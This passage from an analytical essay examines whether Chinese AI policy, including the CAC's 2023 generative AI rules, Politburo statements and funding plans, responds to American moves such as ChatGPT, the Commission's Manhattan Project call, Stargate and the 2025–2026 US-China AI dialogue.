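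Then the economy weakened. Growth fell from 8.4 percent in 2021 to 3.1 percent in 2022, property developers defaulted, and many local governments could not pay salaries. In November and December 2022, people protested in the streets against the Covid lockdowns. The party needed private companies to invest and hire again, so it had a reason to ease the crackdown regardless of ChatGPT.

The slump is therefore a third possible cause of any support Beijing gave AI companies in 2023, along with ChatGPT and the October 2022 chip controls. *Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams, 2025) compares ChatGPT and the controls to two earthquakes.

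China's official interest in AGI also predates ChatGPT. In 2020 Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence under Song-Chun Zhu, a computer-vision expert who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. The city began funding an "AGI Innovation Park" in 2021. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, sees continuity from the 2017 plan to the present, with AGI moving from an implicit aim to an explicit one.

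The evidence that national policy was aimed at AGI as early as 2017 is thin. Johnson quotes a phrase from the 2017 plan about mathematical models for "general artificial intelligence", but also writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term. Translation is part of the problem, since the same Chinese words can mean AGI or general-purpose AI. The local programmes are better evidence, because they show that some officials were funding AGI research two years before ChatGPT. However, Zhu's institute set out to build agents with core human mental abilities, which is a different project from a chatbot trained on internet text.

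### Chatbots in March, draft rules in April

Companies reacted first. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, and opened it to a limited number of people by invitation. Investors were disappointed and Baidu's shares fell. By the end of April, Alibaba, the games company NetEase and the AI company SenseTime had all launched similar services, according to Jiang and Feng's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*. Tech Newsday's *China drafts measures for managing generative AI services* (2023) reported that investment in generative AI was also surging.

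Chinese companies had a commercial opening because OpenAI did not accept registrations from China. People there were buying foreign ChatGPT accounts on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. The companies could see this demand and knew they would not have to compete with the best product for it, so they did not need instructions from the government to pursue it.

Four months is very little time to build a large language model from nothing, so Baidu must have had much of the technology already. ChatGPT seems mainly to have changed what Baidu did with its research, and how quickly.

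The government's first major response was to regulate. On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules for generative AI, which Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Companies would have to submit a security assessment before offering a service to the public. Their models' output would have to reflect "Socialist Core Values", contain nothing that undermined the state and be "true and accurate". One Chinese-Australian engineer said the CAC was making AI join the party before it could do anything else, according to the China Media Project, a research group.

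The draft makes more sense as the next step in the CAC's existing work than as part of an effort solely to catch up with OpenAI. The CAC had already written rules for two earlier kinds of algorithm, and in July 2022, months before ChatGPT, a scholar at a state academy had proposed extending the principle of party control from the media to data in general. ChatGPT gave the CAC a new subject to regulate and probably led it to issue the draft sooner, but American developments had much less influence on the draft's content.

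### One sentence from the Politburo and two plans from Beijing

On 28 April the Politburo, the group of 24 senior leaders at the top of the party, held its regular meeting on the economy. In one sentence of the official summary, it said that China should attach importance to developing general artificial intelligence (AGI), build an environment for innovation and guard against risks. The Politburo had never mentioned AGI in such a statement before.

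The sentence may be less significant than it seems. In Irene and Westgarth's translation, published in *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*, it came straight after a passage about electric vehicles, charging stations and power grids. The state newspaper *Economic Daily* explained the term as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which could describe something well short of a machine that matches people at everything. Still, Chinese officials read such summaries closely for signs of what their superiors want, and this one contained an instruction to promote the technology, seventeen days after the CAC had proposed to restrict it.

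Beijing's city government acted on it within weeks. *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, by Fynn Heide of the research centre GovAI, analyses the two plans the city issued. They dealt mainly with computing power, which one of them called an "urgent" need. The city wanted Alibaba's cloud company and a local supercomputing centre to pool their machines, with subsidies, and apparently to give Beijing's model developers priority. It also planned to borrow capacity from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. A parallel scheme with nine founding members would supply training data.

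The city also promised to fund research on algorithms, including new approaches to general AI, and wanted independent non-profit bodies to develop tests for models. Models that could sway public opinion would need a security assessment. The city encouraged work on "intent alignment", or making a model do what its users intend, which was then mostly a concern of Western laboratories.

Heide sees all this as a clear shift towards the kind of AI that OpenAI and DeepMind were building. It is the best evidence of a reaction to ChatGPT in the government's own policy, because the policy moved towards the kind of technology behind ChatGPT. Before 2023, Beijing's city government had paid for a different kind of AGI research, but now it was collecting chips and text for large models.

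Heide also takes the worry about computing power as a clear sign that American export controls were hurting, but that is less certain. Singer and Sheehan think the controls had only a modest effect at first, because Chinese companies had stockpiles and could still buy Nvidia's modified chips. A city where many companies had just decided to train large models would have run short of chips even without the controls. The controls probably made the shortage more frightening, since nobody knew in early 2023 how much worse it would get.

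### What the CAC gave up

The draft rules met unusually strong resistance. Chinese scholars held round tables and published suggested changes, and companies including Baidu lobbied for a softer text. The consultation closed on 10 May, the CAC approved a final version internally on 23 May, and it issued the rules in July jointly with six other agencies. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, compare the two versions clause by clause. These are the changes that mattered most to developers:

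| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Companies must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Forbidden output | Companies must filter it and, within three months, retrain the model so that it does not recur | Companies must stop it, remove it and report it |
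| Work that does not reach the public | Unclear whether the rules apply | Exempt |

The original rule on training data was impossible to obey, because a large language model learns from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and no company can check that all of it is true. The CAC changed the rule to require companies to try to make their data accurate, rather than guarantee that it was. The exemption may have helped laboratories even more, because it let them build and test models without following the rules until they offered a service to the public.

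The CAC also dropped its proposed fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000), which would have been too small to matter much to a company like Alibaba. It kept the requirements that touched the party's main concern, which were that content uphold socialist values and that services able to influence public opinion undergo a security assessment and be listed in the registry. The final rules were stricter in one respect, because they let inspectors demand the training data itself and not just a description of it.

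Other changes also pointed towards growth. The NDRC signed the final rules second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies, and the order of signatures is a fair guide to influence in Chinese government. The State Council had listed a national AI law among its legislative priorities for 2023, as Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023) notes, but the government later postponed it. By early September eleven companies had reportedly received approval to offer services to the public. Companies registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

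### Fear of falling behind, or a swing between growth and control

The simplest explanation for the softer rules is that ChatGPT frightened Chinese leaders, who saw that American companies were ahead and decided it was too risky to hold their own back. Zhang Linghan, a prominent Chinese legal scholar, expressed this concern in the title of an analysis of the rules, using a phrase common in party circles: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

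In Singer and Sheehan's broader explanation, Chinese AI policy swings between growth and control depending on how confident leaders feel about the economy and Chinese technology. Leaders tighten control over companies when both look strong, as in 2021, and loosen it when both look weak. ChatGPT damaged their confidence in Chinese technology just as the slump was damaging their confidence in the economy.

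The two explanations overlap, because China judges its technology by comparison with America's. Half of Singer and Sheehan's mechanism is therefore a reaction to the American lead. The other half would push policy in the same direction without any American involvement, so it matters which half had more influence on policy.

Singer and Sheehan say the two kinds of confidence moved together from 2017 until 2025, which would make them impossible to separate, but their own account of the earlier years suggests otherwise. From 2017 to early 2020 the economy grew by about 6.5 percent a year, but leaders thought China was still catching up in AI, and they regulated it lightly. The crackdown began in 2020, when growth was only 2.3 percent. In both periods policy followed confidence in technology more closely than growth. That strengthens the case that American progress influences Chinese policy,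 though the evidence covers only two periods, and before 2020 there were few AI rules anywhere for China to tighten.

Neither explanation predicts the draft rules of April 2023. ChatGPT had been out for more than four months and the economy was weak, so on either account Beijing should already have been loosening regulation. A bureaucratic explanation works better. Like the navy in Graham Allison's account of the arms race, a regulator has its own aims, and one whose job is to control content will want to control technology that generates it. Beijing changed course only after companies and scholars had objected, with the American lead as their best argument, and the Politburo had called for development.

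### If American laboratories slowed down

If fear of falling behind drives Chinese policy, an American slowdown would ease that fear. Beijing would have less reason to excuse companies from rules or subsidise their computing, and Chinese effort would fall somewhat. Singer and Sheehan's account points to a similar result when the Chinese economy is healthy, because leaders would feel secure as Chinese models caught up and would return to the kind of rules the CAC first proposed. When the economy is weak, their account gives no clear prediction, because Beijing would still want AI for growth. If Johnson is right that Chinese policy has followed a continuous line, China would carry on regardless, because it wants AGI for its own reasons.

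DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, provides a partial test of China's motives, because it closed much of the gap with American AI while economic growth remained weak. State effort should have slackened if fear of the gap were the main motive, but it increased. Party leaders invited AI pioneers to high-level meetings, local governments and state-owned companies hurried to adopt DeepSeek's models, and in April Xi told the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI. Private investors were less enthusiastic, and venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter.

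Control over AI tightened at the same time, as Singer and Sheehan would expect. Provincial officials reportedly began screening DeepSeek's potential investors, some DeepSeek staff reportedly handed over their passports, and the CAC's new rules required companies to label AI-generated content from September. The party apparently managed to promote AI and tighten control over it in the same year, which fits poorly with any theory that it must choose between the two.

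This counts against the hope that Beijing would relax once it no longer felt behind. But American laboratories were still moving fast in 2025, and Chinese leaders could expect to fall behind again if they stopped. They might respond differently if the gap closed because the American laboratories had slowed down.

An American slowdown could also slow Chinese laboratories directly by leaving them less to copy. Baidu and Alibaba learned from ChatGPT that this kind of product worked and that people wanted it, which saved them from spending money on ideas that would have failed. In Richardson's equation, such demonstrations lower a, the drag of cost, for whoever comes second. The invented country that hardly reacts to its rival, with k = 0.2 and g = 80, cuts its effort only from 100 to 90 when the rival's effort halves. If the loss of demonstrations also raises its drag from 1 to 1.1, its effort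 falls to 90/1.1, or about 82. China could therefore slow down along with the United States even if its leaders ignored what Americans were doing.

How large this effect would be depends on how much Chinese laboratories still copy. They plainly copied a great deal in early 2023. More recently, American companies have attributed much of the performance of Chinese models to distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison of the two countries' policies, disputes this, arguing that the American companies' own figures show only modest access to their models. Distillation is a narrow kind of copying, though. Even without access to a rival's model, a laboratory can learn a lot just from seeing that the rival has made something work. Chinese laboratories probably depend on such lessons less than they did in 2023, since DeepSeek has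 matched some of the best American models, so a slowdown now would set them back less than one would have then.

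## Calls for an American Manhattan Project and the Chinese response

Chinese leaders saw from ChatGPT what an American company had already built. Two years later, people in Washington began announcing what the United States should build next, and compared it to the Manhattan Project. If such announcements alone provoke Beijing, American politicians could help prevent a race by not making them.

### What the Commission asked for

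The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) has twelve members, chosen by party leaders in Congress. The top recommendation in its annual report, published on 19 November 2024, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the report's technology chapter, recommended that Congress give the government money and authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement, so that suppliers had to fill those orders first. This would have been a large purchasing programme rather than a secret laboratory. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed it, told Axios in February 2025 that the atomic bomb and the moon landing had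 also depended on contracts with industry.

The chapter contains good evidence that China was investing heavily in AI. It cites an estimate that the Chinese state had put more than $150 billion into chips since 2014, and a target of raising the country's total computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025. It also describes "AI Plus", a policy for spreading AI through the economy. But a country could do all of this without trying to reach AGI first. The Commission itself also judged that the United States led in most of what AI depends on, including advanced chips, computing power and models.

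The Commission also concluded that American export controls, together with China's own ambitions, had made China's chip industry develop faster and spend more. It still recommended a much larger American effort.

### Lovely's criticism

Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely published his objections the same day in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He had looked for evidence in the commission's 793-page report and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He did not claim to know that China wasn't racing, but he complained that Reuters had printed Helberg's remark unchallenged and that far more people would read the news story than the report.

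Lovely compared this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union actually had four intercontinental missiles, and the United States had dozens. The comparison is fair as a warning, but Wohlstetter found that later American estimates were too low. The Cold War record is therefore no guide to whether Americans are more likely to overestimate or underestimate China.

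Some of his other arguments are weaker. China's 2017 AI plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry by 2030, which Lovely put at about $190 billion in today's money. Because a market forecast for China for 2030 was $155 billion, he concluded that Beijing was planning for ordinary growth. But the State Council set that target five years before ChatGPT, and the size of an industry is weak evidence of what its laboratories are trying to build.

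He also found technical errors by the Commission, such as references to a "ChatGPT-3" that never existed, but these have no bearing on Chinese intentions. The Commission's definition of AGI is a more serious problem, because it covers systems "as good as or better than" people but also requires them to surpass the sharpest minds at every task. Congress could not have used this definition to tell when the programme had succeeded.

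### Kuiken's and Gwern's replies

Kuiken defended the recommendation without claiming that China was racing. He told Axios that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time, and not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. He had told the other commissioners the same thing when he first suggested the programme. Asked whether people might lose control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government.

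Like McNamara's planners, Kuiken was preparing for the "worst plausible case". If Chinese planners reason the same way, a public American call for a crash programme gives them much more evidence than Kuiken had.

Gwern, a pseudonymous American essayist, replied to Lovely that "there is no Chinese Manhattan Project". In the comment, which Obsolete reprinted in full, he passed on the impressions of Steve Hsu, a physicist who had met investors, officials and researchers in Beijing and Shanghai. Hsu had long predicted that Chinese science would overtake the West, so he had no obvious reason to play down China's ambitions. Yet he found no interest in an AI arms race. Nobody wanted to risk a billion dollars on training a single model without explicit support from the top, and people were confident that China could catch up a few years later and make more money from the technology.

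That is a second-hand account of conversations in 2024, before DeepSeek's success. Gwern's own argument depends on it less. He asked what the United States would do after winning. He argued that building AGI would show China that it was possible and something about how to do it, and that China would then start a real crash programme. The United States would have a lead of a year or two and no plan for using it. Supporters of racing, such as Aschenbrenner, think a lead would give time for safety work, so much of the disagreement is about how long the lead would last and how it could be used.

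The history of the bomb partly supports Gwern. The Soviet Union began a small nuclear weapons programme during the war, after its spies reported on Western work, and turned it into a crash programme in August 1945, after Hiroshima. China's leaders decided to build a bomb in 1955. They later named the effort Project 596 for the month, June 1959, when Moscow broke its promise to provide a sample weapon. Both countries already wanted a bomb, and a demonstration or a denial of help made the work urgent. Neither case shows that a declaration alone would do the same.

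### Stargate and the money of January 2025

Public replies from Beijing to the Commission's AGI recommendation are hard to find. The recommendation was not binding, so Chinese officials may have seen no need to answer it. The Trump administration then made a series of larger announcements, which were harder to ignore.

On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, Trump presented Stargate at the White House. Under this privately funded plan, OpenAI, the Japanese investment company SoftBank, the software company Oracle and other investors would spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. The White House setting made it look like a national project.

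Two Chinese financing plans from the same month look like replies. One, a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), was registered on 17 January, four days before Stargate was announced, so it can't have been a response to that. It did come 59 days after the Commission's report, but most of its capital came from money Beijing had already raised in May 2024 for the third phase of the Big Fund.

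The other plan came from the state-owned Bank of China. On 23 January, two days after Stargate was announced, it promised at least 1 trillion yuan of financing over five years for AI companies and their suppliers. The bank is unlikely to have designed the programme in two days, but it could have brought the announcement forward. The plan was worth about $28 billion a year, much less than Stargate's $125 billion a year, and companies would have to repay any part that came as loans.

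DeepSeek's release of its R1 model on 20 January, the day before Stargate was announced, makes the timing even harder to interpret. Almost anything China did in the following months could have been a response to either. Stargate gave Chinese officials a reason to worry about falling behind, and R1 gave them and Chinese companies a reason to think spending on AI would produce results.

DeepSeek seems the better explanation for what companies did. In February Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years, more than six times the size of the national AI fund. After DeepSeek released R1, many Chinese businesses wanted to use AI models, and Alibaba rents out the computers that run them. Alibaba would have had a good commercial reason to invest even if Trump had never announced Stargate.

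### The Politburo session of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, its first on the subject since October 2018. These sessions take place roughly every six weeks, with a lecture by an outside expert followed by a speech from Xi. State media published a summary, which CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) translates in full.

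How much the session's best-known phrase sounds like a race depends on the translation. In CSET's version, Xi talks about how to "win superiority in the field of AI". In Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*, he wants to "gain an advantage". In both, he says that this requires breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, and that China should concentrate on mastering advanced chips and basic software. He also admitted that China still had gaps to close.

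In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a collection of comments by specialists, Paul Triolo calls Xi's passage about chips and software a "direct response" to American policy. He mentions the worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, then about to take effect. He also thinks Chinese leaders increasingly believed that the United States meant to race to AGI and use it to gain a decisive advantage over China. This is the closest thing to evidence that American declarations were worrying Beijing, but it is Triolo's judgment of what the leaders thought, and Xi said nothing about it in the published summary. Xi's call for Chinese chips also continued a long-standing policy.

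Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little the message had changed since 2018. The summary does not mention AGI, superintelligence or even large language models. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was known for his work on computer vision and pattern recognition, which would have made him an odd choice if the Politburo had met to plan a response to an American AGI programme.

Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, read the session as a sign that China wants to win by using AI rather than by reaching AGI first. She added that after ChatGPT's release, the government worked to make data and computing power more widely available instead of concentrating resources on a few chosen AGI companies. Geopolitechs noted that Xi wanted companies to lead AI innovation, a job China had traditionally given to universities and state institutes.

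Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, warns against concluding that Beijing opposes AGI. She thinks officials tacitly support it as long as it is useful to the economy and has basic safeguards.

Xi also said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", and called for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Chinese leaders had never called the risks unprecedented before, according to Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing. Xi did not say which risks he meant. The warning doesn't rule out a race, since American laboratories have issued similar warnings while moving as fast as they could.

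### The AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which says the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Three days later, Premier Li Qiang told an AI conference in Shanghai that the technology could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI, and China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan.

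The contrast suited Beijing well, but much of it was due to coincidental timing. Shanghai holds the conference every summer, and the governance plan built on an initiative that Xi had announced in October 2023. Li may have adjusted his speech after reading the American plan, but Beijing could not have written its own plan and arranged for foreign delegations to attend in three days.

AI Plus also predates the American announcements. Li introduced the policy in March 2024, eight months before the Commission's report. In August 2025, the State Council issued detailed instructions that aim for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent of potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. These targets concern how widely people use AI, so a country could meet them with models a year or two behind the best.

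The Genesis Mission came closest of any American announcement to the Commission's language. In an executive order of 24 November 2025, Trump called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He directed the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data, train AI models on them and use AI agents to speed up research. The order provided no new money and was aimed at scientific discovery, not AGI.

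In this case China acted first. Johnson reports that Xi called in April for AI to change how scientists do research, and that the State Council asked in August for faster work on AI models for science. If either government copied the other, it was more likely the American one, though both could have noticed independently that AI was becoming useful to scientists.

| American declaration | Chinese measure soon afterwards | Gap | Earlier origin of the Chinese measure |
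|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's report, 19 November 2024 | National AI fund, 17 January 2025 | 59 days | Most of its capital came from a fund raised in May 2024 |
| Stargate, 21 January 2025 | Bank of China financing plan, 23 January 2025 | 2 days | Unclear, but too large to design in two days |
| AI Action Plan, 23 July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan, 26 July 2025 | 3 days | Initiative of October 2023 |
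| AI Action Plan, 23 July 2025 | Detailed AI Plus instructions, 26 August 2025 | 34 days | Policy announced in March 2024 |
| Genesis Mission, 24 November 2025 | 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Less than four months | Party proposals of October 2025 |

Both governments announce AI policies so often that some Chinese measure will follow soon after almost any American one, so the sequence in the first three columns does not show that China was responding to the American declarations. The declarations might still have made the Chinese measures larger or quicker, but nobody has shown that they did.

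The last row is the hardest to dismiss, because the Five-Year Plan mentions AGI and appeared sixteen months after the Commission called for a race to AGI. However, the State Council had already used the Chinese term for AGI in its 2017 AI plan, and the new plan's cautious promise to explore AGI falls far short of a crash programme. By then DeepSeek had also made AGI seem more achievable for a Chinese company.

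### Is China racing to AGI?

Johnson makes the most detailed case that Beijing is pursuing AGI in earnest. He argues that the party wants both advanced research and wide use of AI, and that each helps the other. Wide use brings growth and public support, while research gives China advanced AI that foreigners cannot take away. Evidence that Beijing cares about applications therefore does not show that it is indifferent to AGI.

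China's interest in applications does not prove that it has no larger ambitions, though commentators sometimes treat it as proof. American companies sell office software while trying to build AGI.

Johnson's argument supports his conclusion better than his documents do. He says the AI Plus instructions effectively made "applied AGI" a benchmark for modernising the country, but the passages he quotes are about AI agents, scientific models and companies built around AI, and the link to AGI is his own.

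The ambiguity of the Chinese term for AGI also weakens some of Johnson's examples. He cites a December 2023 contest in Inner Mongolia that drew more than 120 companies, and one in Anhui province with more than 300 teams. Both were for "innovation application" of general AI. They make more sense as competitions to find uses for chatbots and similar models than as research into machines that match people at everything.

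An April 2025 notice from Shanghai's city government is stronger evidence. It set out a research programme with separate branches for robots, science, spatial reasoning, groups of AI systems and brain-inspired designs. The Chinese Academy of Sciences also set up a centre for AGI software in 2024. These programmes show that parts of the Chinese state pay for research into more general AI, but not that they are rushing to develop it before the Americans.

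Johnson also quotes Wu Yongming, the head of Alibaba, who said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. If an American executive had said this, few people would doubt that the company was trying to build superintelligence. But Wu also had cloud computing to sell, and one company's ambition does not amount to a national programme.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, takes nearly the opposite view in a chapter called "The Most Dangerous Fiction". He argues that Americans and people linked to them are mainly responsible for the story that China is racing to superintelligence. For example, Helberg made his claim without evidence from the report he had helped to write. In November 2024 OpenAI's chief lobbyist warned a Washington think tank about a "compute gap" with China, according to Obsolete. Rendall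 and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing rivals, and Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

American AI companies benefit from this story, because a government that fears China is less likely to regulate them and more likely to help them build data centres. This commercial motive is a good reason to check what they say about Beijing, but it doesn't make the claim false.

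Johnson and Loke disagree less than they appear to. Johnson mostly shows that China wants AGI and funds some research towards it, while Loke denies that Beijing sees the competition as a race to get there first. Both can be right. Whether Beijing sees a race matters more for American policy, because a country that wants AGI eventually may still be willing to let others take the risks of going first.

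How China allocates its chips would be a better guide than official phrases. China has too few advanced chips, so a government determined to reach AGI first would probably take them from other users and give them to one or two laboratories. Instead, Beijing has tried to share computing power more widely and has kept out many of the Nvidia chips its laboratories wanted. The one Chinese effort that reporters have compared to the Manhattan Project, the secret lithography programme, is meant to produce better chipmaking machines. A hidden AGI programme is possible, but it would need many of the chips that Chinese companies are already competing for.

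### Talk of restraint in 2026

American language about AI became more mixed in 2026. Trump still wanted to win, but he also agreed to discuss the dangers with Xi. In July, after Trump said he and Xi would talk about AI, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that China was willing to carry out what the two leaders had agreed on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026).

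Xi visited Washington in September. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he said that "AI must be kept under human control". He added that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other". The second remark was probably also a complaint about export controls, so the whole passage should not be read as an offer to slow down.

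The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for handling serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from growing.

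The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. But the Chinese government's own statement, quoted with the American one in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), called the new forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". American officials may now use "super intelligence" to mean any AI at all, so their statements about it are poor evidence of whether either country is trying to build AI far more capable than people.

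In October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for China and the United States to discuss AI rules and standards that could apply worldwide, as reported in Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A dialogue on AI safety was due in November. Three days before the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to chips in foreign data centres. China's foreign ministry said this went against the two sides' consensus, but Stan reported the next day that the first dialogue was still expected, although American and Chinese officials had discussed AI risks once before, in Geneva in May 2024.

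By 5 December neither government appeared to have announced that the new dialogue had taken place. The leaders did discuss AI when they met on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives a more hopeful account, in which the leaders agreed on basic safety measures and discussed superintelligence without defining it. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This would extend Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans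 should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Bessent also said that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement on military AI, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. So the United States had offered to talk about accidents and weapons, but not to develop AI more slowly. China had no American slowdown to respond to, and its friendly words are little evidence of how it would respond to one.

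American declarations seem to have had little effect on what China says about AI in public. Chinese leaders called for cooperation three days after the AI Action Plan declared a race, and again after Trump agreed to a dialogue. They may mean it, and because China is behind, it also has an obvious interest in rules that might hold back the United States.

OpenAI made a more direct proposal for restraint on 30 November. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of its founders, suggested that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported that month. Laboratories would raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Within four days, Anthropic, an American competitor, offered to work with OpenAI, although it doubted that OpenAI's suggested measure, how well a model predicts text, would work. No Chinese official or company appears to have replied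 by 5 December.

Five days is too short to conclude much from that silence. Chinese companies would also give up little at first by accepting, because a limit on the most capable models would restrict the American leaders before anyone behind them. If American laboratories stopped at the limit and Chinese ones caught up, the Chinese laboratories would face a harder choice between stopping too and taking the lead for the first time.
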